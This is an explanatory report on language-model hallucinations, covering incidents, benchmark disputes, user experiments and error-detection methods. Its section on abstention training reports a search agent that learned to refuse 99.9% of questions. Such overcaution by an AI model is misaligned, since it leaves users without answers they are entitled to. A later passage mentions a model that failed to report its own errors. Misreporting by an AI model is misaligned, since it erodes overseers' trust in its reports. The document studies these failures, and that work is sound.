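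The best-known case in consulting is a report that Deloitte delivered to Australia's employment department in 2025, for about A$440,000, on the computer system behind penalties for people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, uncovered the errors when he noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had not written. He knew the field well enough to find the title implausible, which most readers of a government report would not. The Deloitte report also cited other works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

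### Bans and disclosure rules for publishers

Stack Overflow banned generated answers in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Its moderators said that the answers looked good but were too often wrong, and that people could post them faster than volunteers could check them. Under the ban, users are responsible for the answers they post, and moderators can suspend the accounts of those who break it.

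The ban is hard to enforce because moderators have to recognise generated text. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment usually recognised ChatGPT's answers, but they could compare each one with a human answer. In 2023 the company restricted suspensions based on suspected AI use, arguing that moderators were punishing innocent people, and many moderators went on strike. The number of suspensions wouldn't show whether answers had become more accurate, because moderators can remove correct generated answers and miss wrong ones.

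Research venues have mostly required authors to disclose their use of AI instead of banning it. ICLR's rules for its 2026 conference required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for everything in the paper. Papers that broke these rules could be rejected. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, also holds authors fully responsible for the text, however they produced it. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. It had been receiving large numbers of such papers, many of them written quickly with AI.

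Under the October rule, peer reviewers do the first check, but peer reviewers missed the invented references at NeurIPS. The rule may still reduce the number of careless papers, because getting through peer review takes more effort than uploading a file. GPTZero's two scans can't show whether disclosure rules work, because one covered accepted papers and the other covered submissions to a different conference.

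### How OpenAI measures errors in ChatGPT conversations

The company that runs a chat model sees far more of the model's mistakes than any court or publisher does. ChatGPT users can flag an answer as factually wrong, and OpenAI has turned some of these conversations, with identifying details removed, into a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: the share of the model's new replies that contain any factual error, and how often the model repeats the error that the user flagged.

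These are real requests rather than exam questions, but they aren't typical. OpenAI chose them because earlier models had got them wrong, and it warns that the error rates should be much higher than in everyday use. The selection may also favour a new model. If some of the conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, then Sol is being tested partly on questions chosen because it had failed them. The test also can't include errors that users never noticed, such as a false citation that nobody looked up.

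OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol on this test, especially when it has little time to reason. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". That is probably a different test, which measures whether a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI also writes in the post that Astra makes such claims about a third as often as Sol, which matches the two rates.

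Those figures changed twice in little more than a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post:

| When | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's rate as a share of Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 34% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 21% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 34% |

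For about a day, Astra appeared to make a fifth as many errors as Sol instead of a third. OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. A variation of that size is as large as Astra's whole error rate. OpenAI said it had corrected the post to give its best estimates, but it did not explain this particular change.

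Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained that the system card gave barely any details of the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. That number determines how much a result can vary by chance. For an error rate p measured on n independent replies, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A reader needs to know how many replies were tested to judge whether a change in a measured rate is likely to be chance. With 200 replies, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of about 2.8 percentage points either way, so a second run could easily give 2%. With 5,000 replies, the margin is about 0.6 points, and a fall to 2% would suggest that something in the test had changed.

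The published figures are also each model's best results across effort settings, and OpenAI notes that the models it tests may answer slightly differently from those in ChatGPT. So 4.2% is not the chance that a ChatGPT reply contains a false statement. If the benchmark covers only what a model claims about itself, the figure has little bearing on answers about law or medicine. It is more useful for comparing Astra with Sol, if OpenAI ran both models under the same conditions.

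### Full Fact's daily questions

Outsiders can test live products with their own questions, though they can't see other people's conversations. Full Fact did this for its October 2026 audit, which scored repeated answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. To score well on consistency, a chat model had to give materially the same answer from day to day and when the question was reworded.

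No model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. In a handful of cases, however, models were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. A user who got a worse answer one day would have had no sign that the same model had answered better on another.

Full Fact chose the questions in advance and kept the good answers as well as the bad, so its audit can show how often models failed on those questions. But the audit used 22 hand-marked questions about British public life, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in medicine or engineering.

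In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chat models about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, but a user with an obscure technical question can't count on anyone having published a correction.

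## Experiments with users: who notices a wrong answer

When nobody has published a correction, only the user can catch an error. Records of real use don't reveal the errors that nobody notices. In an experiment, however, researchers know which answers are wrong and can show different people different versions of the same answer.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some got multiple-choice questions, from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered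 by GPT-4o mini.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers defined the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "true". Readers did not see these probabilities. In an illustration of the method, the model's confidence in its answer is 46%, and a reader who has seen only the explanation estimates it at 95%.

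The calibration gap is the difference between the model's calibration error and the readers'. The readers' error was much larger in all three groups. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

The discrimination gap concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. On the discrimination scores below, 50% is no better than chance.

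| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained a fairly good warning of errors, and very little of it reached the reader through the explanation.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated the calibration gap. The researchers chose questions spread evenly over the models' confidence levels, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a model that is mostly right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions can't easily explain the discrimination gap, since a reader who overrates every answer can still rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

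In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in long explanations than in short ones (the data were 25 times more likely if length had an effect than if it had none), but long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

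Training a model on human rankings, as OpenAI did with the first ChatGPT, may therefore teach it to write at a length that raises readers' confidence without helping them judge whether the answer is correct.

### Fluent and friendly wording

*Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 study at Radboud University, tested fluent and curt answers, with correct and false versions of each. Most participants missed the errors, although they had passed a quiz on the topic. Evidently, readers can be familiar with a subject and still not know the particular fact that an answer gets wrong.

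Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar used false health advice to study the effect of a chatbot's tone. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar attribute this to a conversational tone weakening the common prejudice that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Although often unfair, this prejudice would have protected people from the false advice here.

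The researchers also gave participants access to a website for verifying the advice, which made people more sceptical. Only half used it, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of an experiment with 477 adults that appears to be the same one. People who choose to check are probably more sceptical to begin with, so comparing them with people who didn't check would overstate the website's effect.

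Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested what happens when AI advice is regularly wrong. PCWPlus' Hungarian report *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With the AI's advice, they were right only a third as often and more than twice as confident in their answers.

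An experiment using an assistant that is regularly wrong by design can show how a wrong answer affects someone who has only a faint memory to check it against. Laypeople with questions about tax or medicine are often in that position. The experiment can't show the average effect of a chat model that is mostly right.

### Medical scenarios with and without a chat model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people hold whole conversations with a model instead of judging finished answers. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined having the symptoms described in one or two of ten scenarios. They then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice.

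Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, so the study compared chat models with ordinary research rather than with no help. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

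Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. They chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

People with a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's odds were 0.88, or a success rate of about 47%.

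The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared. The table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

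The first drop occurred when users passed information to the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say. One user deliberately held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it.

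The models also made mistakes with the information they did receive. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model wrote about a single unimportant term, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

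The second drop came between the model's replies and the participants' final answers. When the model had named a relevant condition, participants included one in their answer only about half the time, even assuming that every correct answer came from the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

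Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a list needs only one match to count as correct and a shorter list has fewer chances of a match. But the scoring doesn't explain the low precision of the participants' lists.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to imagine being ill, and may have tried less hard than someone in pain. The models are also two years old, but more medical knowledge could hardly have improved their results on the full scenarios, where they already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. A newer model could do better by asking about symptoms the user left out and by making its most likely suggestion stand out, but only a new trial with people would show whether it does.

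Simulated users wouldn't be a good substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. They also struggled with different scenarios than real people did. This suggests that the simulated users in multi-turn tests, who always supply every detail, may make conversations look easier than they are.

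### Warnings and hedged wording

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the model may be wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine text, text with a minor hallucination and text with a major one. Some first saw a warning about hallucinations. The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of false text but had no significant effect on ratings of genuine text. Warned participants also clicked "dislike" more often, but they were about as likely as the others to "like" or share what they read.

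Designers would hope for this result, since a warning that lowered every rating equally wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. But the participants were rating accuracy because the researchers had asked them to. A user who wants to finish a letter isn't rating accuracy, and may soon stop noticing a warning that appears under every reply.

A system can warn users that an answer may be wrong by hedging it. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, found that the models of the time systematically failed to express uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, published the same year by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions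 right. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

Hedging helps readers only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" versions of answers regardless of how confident the models really were. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is their velocity, but some versions of the explanation began with a statement that the model was not sure of it, which would have led a reader who took it seriously to doubt a right answer.

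The researchers then calculated what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence, using only the responses in which it already did, such as low-probability answers that came with "not sure". Both gaps narrowed, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the answers participants chose themselves were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone find a better one if they don't know the subject and can consult only the model. Outside the experiment, a doubtful reader could look the answer up, and most of the benefit of honest hedging would have to come from that.

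### Highlighted passages and displayed sources

Some systems mark individual words or claims as uncertain, because readers can't tell from a hedge at the top of a long answer which sentence to doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared showing a model's uncertainty for single tokens, for relations (statements that connect one thing with another) and for the whole answer.

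| Where the uncertainty appeared | Effect on users |
|---|---|
| Single tokens | They agreed with the AI more often, without getting better at detecting errors |
| Relations | They clicked fewer links, searched the web less and felt less confident in their own answers |
| The whole answer | They felt less confident in their own answers |

Users agreed with the AI more when tokens were marked, although the marks are meant to have the opposite effect. People may treat the unmarked words as approved, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Marking relations seems to have replaced checking rather than encouraged it. Users reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty marks, and consulted outside sources less.

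*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a technique for marking doubtful passages, also warns that a false claim left unmarked can look safe. The problem is worst when a model repeats the same false claim every time it answers, because methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers find none and leave the claim unmarked.

Sources let the reader check an answer against something outside the model. The follow-up to the hedging experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), tested explanations and sources with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, which would show the reader a specific fault instead of an estimate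 of uncertainty.

But sources can also reassure people who never open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, though their trust typically fell once they looked the references up. The literature review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) likewise finds that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can increase trust even when the support is weak. Both effects matter more now that models seldom invent references, because a working link looks credible even when the page doesn't support the claim.

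People may judge accuracy better when they do the searching themselves. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) gave 560 people genuine and hallucinated text with no search results, a fixed set of results, or the chance to run their own searches. Both search conditions made people rate the hallucinated text as less accurate. Only those who ran their own searches also rated the genuine text as more accurate, and they were more confident in their ratings.

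*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested confidence and source indicators in a chat interface, and participants trusted correct answers only slightly more than wrong ones.

### How often people check

All these measures depend on what people do outside experiments. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

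The 66% includes anyone who relied on an answer without checking it even once, for something as minor as the wording of an invitation, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that people leave unchecked. The figure is also self-reported, and "checking" can mean opening the cited judgment or just reading the answer twice. People may remember the times they found a mistake better than the many times they didn't look, and few like to admit carelessness to an employer's consultants.

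*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* shows that people's own accounts of their strategies may reveal little about what they did. The 2026 study recorded 77 people as they used a chat model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the model. Afterwards, some participants described their strategies vaguely or wrote about their feelings towards the model instead of what they had done.

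In the recordings, as summarized in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who accepted few of the false statements studied the task carefully first and then worked through the material in small steps. Those who accepted many tended to skip that reading, copy whole paragraphs and go back to the model repeatedly. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway. Asking the model again could not have helped them, because the researchers had set it to stick to its false statement when challenged.

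These are correlations among 77 people, and careful readers may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, people who read the article before asking for a summary can compare the two, so the habit itself plausibly protects them.

Recordings of ordinary conversations are less useful for measuring whether users check answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they show what a user writes next but mostly not what the user believes or later decides. A user who checks the answer in a textbook without writing anything further looks the same in the log as one who copies the answer and leaves.

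### When people do better with a chat model

People who miss a model's errors can still do better with the model than without it. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right. In an earlier study, non-specialists working without a model got 35% right on similar questions. The comparison is loose because the people and questions differed, but a gap of 16 points is large. GPT-3.5 was right 52% of the time, so its users gained mostly by agreeing with it.

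Participants went along with the model in 82% of their answers. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The effect of overriding on overall accuracy is

$$\Delta = s\,(h - m)$$

Overriding the model's answers changes accuracy by s × (h − m), where s is the share of answers the person overrides, and h and m are how often the person and the model, respectively, are right on those questions. For these participants, the change was 0.18 × (0.33 − 0.39), a loss of about 1 percentage point. They rejected enough correct answers to cancel out the errors they caught.

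The better the model, the harder it is to gain by overriding it. If a model is right 95% of the time, a user who always agrees with it is too, and a user who objects at random does worse. This is the strongest argument against teaching people to distrust every answer. But it assumes that the model has received the whole question, and people in the medical trial didn't manage to provide it. A chat model also has to beat what people would otherwise use, and the trial's control group could search the web. The people who scored 35% could not, judging by the design of most such tests.

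Specialist knowledge can raise h, because a specialist may already know the right answer. Illingworth recognised an invented finding at once, and Rudge knew that a colleague had never written the book that Deloitte cited. But the knowledge has to cover the exact point in question. General training in programming wasn't enough for the programmers who overlooked 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers.

Specialists, like the members of the public, do not always know when to defer to an AI, and they can fail to use its good advice well. Bean and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another trial, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone again did better.

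Expertise probably helps most before the model answers, when the user decides what to tell it. Doctors interview their patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter. A doctor who asks a chat model about a headache will mention how suddenly it began.

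## Trials of ways to prevent and catch errors

Suppose an answer to a technical question makes 12 separate claims, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{12} \approx 0.46$$

A check that catches four in five errors lowers the risk of error in each claim from 5% to 1%. This is a large improvement, but a 12-claim answer still has a 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11 chance of containing at least one error, or about one in nine.

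Treating errors as independent is a simplification. A model that misreads the question may get all 12 claims wrong, then make no errors in its next ten answers. With the same 5% risk per claim, the chance that an answer contains at least one error could be as low as 5%, if all 12 claims are always wrong together, or as high as 60%, if no answer contains more than one error. The errors that a check misses may also share a cause, and then repeating the check won't find them.

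Checks also flag correct claims. If this one flags a tenth of them, the average answer gets about 1.1 false alarms and 0.5 justified ones. A reader who finds that most flags are mistaken may stop looking at them.

### Training a model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues want tests to penalise wrong answers, and developers can also penalise them during training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each practice question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A simple scheme for teaching a model to abstain gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

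In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how rewarding abstention can go wrong. Early in training, all of the model's attempts at many questions are either wrong answers or abstentions. The abstentions always score better, so the model learns to abstain more, often until it abstains on everything. All its attempts then get the same score, and it can learn nothing more from training. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. Agents trained on ordinary examples got 53% right.

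KARL rewards an abstention only if every attempt at the question fails. If even one attempt is right, the model has some access to the answer, and abstaining costs as much as an error. KARL also starts with a stage that mainly rewards right answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on general knowledge questions:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
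| None, only an instruction to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Gao and colleagues present KARL as a way to cut hallucinations while maintaining accuracy. It does so compared with the untrained model, but the same model got 56.3% right when training rewarded only right answers. Compared with that version, KARL gives 13.6 percentage points fewer right answers and 27 points fewer wrong ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. If it does more than one and a half times as much harm, the fixed rewards work better than KARL. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing the reward for "I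 don't know" directly controls this trade-off.

### Jais 3 and Gemini 4

The most cautious models with published details are the six in *Jais 3* (2026), which are open models built for Arabic speakers by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners. On SimpleQA Verified, they abstained on 80% to 94% of the English questions they did not answer correctly, and on 68% to 84% of the Arabic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on less than 2% of such questions in either language.

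That measure leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. The shares of all questions, worked out from the published scores, look less flattering for the largest Jais 3 model:

| Model | SimpleQA Verified: right | SimpleQA Verified: wrong | AA-Omniscience: right | AA-Omniscience: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 (375 billion parameters) | 3% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 27% | 44% | 30% |
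| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 25% | 64% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 28% | 71% | 28% |

On SimpleQA Verified, Jais 3 declined to answer 91% of the questions and got about two thirds of the rest wrong. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave only slightly more wrong answers than Jais 3 but three times as many right ones.

Jais 3 withheld some answers that would have been correct. When the developers set it to think less before answering, it almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA Verified, and its F-score rose at every model size because it answered far more often. They did not isolate which part of the training made it abstain. Abstaining might suit an agent that can search for missing information, but the tests allowed no searching.

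Google's models have changed more abruptly. The Decoder reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%, and Carbon also answered more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro had. It is unclear how Google did this. The company announced Carbon without a technical report, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026).

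The low rates may also depend on the wording of a test's instructions. The instructions for AA-Omniscience state that abstaining is better than being wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 54% of the questions it didn't answer correctly on that test, but on none of those it didn't answer correctly on SimpleQA Verified. If Gemini 4 behaves the same way, someone who doesn't ask for caution will get more guesses than the leaderboard suggests.

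### How many right answers does caution cost?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term "utility tax" for the right answers lost when a model withholds answers it is unsure of. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and well calibrated, but whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with a discrimination score of 71% (50% is chance). To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With a score of 85%, near the top of what they found in published tests on factual questions, it still lost about 28%. The loss became negligible only with a score of 95%. They conjecture that models may never separate truth from error well enough to avoid this loss, and would prefer a model to give its doubtful answers and be honest about its doubt.

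Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out five months later, seems to withhold a smaller share of its right answers. It got 59% of AA-Omniscience right and 5% wrong. If it would have got 68% right when made to answer every question, the score Claude Fable 5.1 got while guessing freely, then it withheld about 13% of its right answers and avoided more than four fifths of its wrong ones. The 68% is a guess, and Carbon may know more than that, but it would have to know far more for the share of right answers withheld to reach half.

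### Asking the same question several times

Software can also look for errors after the model has answered. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but vary its answer when it is guessing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that samples several replies and looks for sentences in the original answer that they contradict. Semantic entropy, a more refined method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than in wording.

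*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The software puts the same question to the model K times. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, and there are M groups, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times for the default timeout of a little-used software library. Six answers give 30 seconds, three give 60 seconds and one gives 10. One of the six is worded "half a minute", which would count as a disagreement if the answers weren't grouped by meaning. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.90 (with natural logarithms). Dividing by log 10, the highest possible entropy for ten answers, gives a score of 0.39. The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 1, when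 all ten differ.

Yona and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an average discrimination score of 79% across 30 combinations of models and tasks in the original study. In later work by other researchers, confidence signals reached at most 79% for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 68% to 72% for GPT-4o mini on biographies. These are all older models. Semantic entropy also multiplies the computation needed, since it requires generating several answers to each question and comparing them.

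The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes every time. If all ten answers give 60 seconds and the true default is 30, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on a standard set of questions and found that in about 12% of hallucinations, the model gave an identical wrong answer in all ten runs. The method must miss more than that, because errors that vary only a little also get a low score. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

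Rewording the question exposes some repeated errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur however it is phrased. If rewording produces the right answer, the model already had the knowledge. (The paper calls the recurring errors "confabulations". According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues used that word for nearly the opposite, the arbitrary errors that semantic entropy can detect.) A user can ask the reworded question in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer doesn't influence the next one. If the answers differ, the user has good reason to doubt them, but matching answers are only weak evidence of correctness because some errors recur under any phrasing.

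### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe looks for signs of error inside the model, so it needs only one answer. Researchers collect many answers that they have already marked as right or wrong and record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers h, as it produces each one. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

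is high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. For a new answer, the probe only has to multiply and add. One variant, from 2024, predicts the semantic entropy from a single run, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* also describes newer probes designed for long texts. Internal activity can carry a sign of error even when the wording of the answer is overconfident.

Probes do poorly on kinds of questions they weren't trained on, so a probe trained on history questions may fail on drug interactions without any warning to the user. Yona and colleagues treat this poor transfer as evidence that the model's internal state often lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also point to factual errors that a model makes with high internal confidence. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for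 ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Models that check their own and each other's answers

Another common approach is to have the model review its answer, or to have several copies discuss the question. Using several copies is meant to filter out mistakes that they don't share. If three copies are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority is wrong only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* claims that its system guarantees reliable outputs through redundancy, but redundancy can't guarantee much when the copies make the same mistakes.

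Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested this on exam questions, questions about patients' discharge notes, and the task of finding unsupported statements in a discharge summary. They ran four models on 200 items of each, with four set-ups:

- A single copy of the model answers alone.
- Three "specialists" answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
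- Three copies debate for two rounds, and another writes the final answer.
- Three copies make proposals, three more revise them, and another combines the results.

Many studies grade only the final answer, but doctors also act on the reasons given for it. Jang and colleagues therefore had a language model split each written explanation into claims and check each one against the patient's notes or medical references.

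The group got a better score than the single copy in 23 of 36 comparisons, but its explanations did not improve correspondingly. Hallucinations clearly decreased in four comparisons, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly increased in eight, spread over the other three models. In the remaining 24, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Chance alone would produce about two clear changes in 36 comparisons, so most of the 12 are probably real.

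In one case, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the exam questions, the panel reduced the share of claims that a reference contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9% but increased the share that no reference could confirm or refute from 14.7% to 17.4%. The second share is an upper bound on invented claims, since some of those claims may be true but missing from the references. A doctor would still find them harder to check.

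Adding copies made little difference, but contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4% when GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama 3.2 3B as the model that wrote the final answer in the three-stage set-up. GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six Llama copies did not improve accuracy on this measure.

The researchers also showed each model its own flagged errors and had it rewrite the explanation. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53%, whereas Llama 3.2 3B did not measurably improve. This was easier than full self-correction, because a separate judge had already found the errors, and models are better at fixing mistakes than at finding them. The four models were fairly small and ran with reasoning turned off, so the strongest models of late 2026 may review their work better, though they may still miss their own hallucinations. Yona and colleagues describe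 a model that researchers had trained to confess deliberate safety violations but that did not confess its hallucinations, presumably because it had no sign that they were wrong.

A checker that is given the correct facts has an advantage, but it still makes mistakes. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) take facts from a structured database and ask a model for, say, a short overview of Robin Williams that includes his occupation, birthplace and children. Software checks whether the reply describes the right person and contains the three facts. It agreed with human judgement 79% of the time on the person and 88% on the facts. With that level of agreement, a checker can reduce errors in a long answer but can't guarantee that none remain.

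### Running code and checking proofs

Some answers can be tested without human judgement. If a model recommends an invented function such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, running the line produces an error at once. A program that runs can still give a wrong result, so programmers write tests that compare its output with known answers. The tests catch errors only in the cases they cover.

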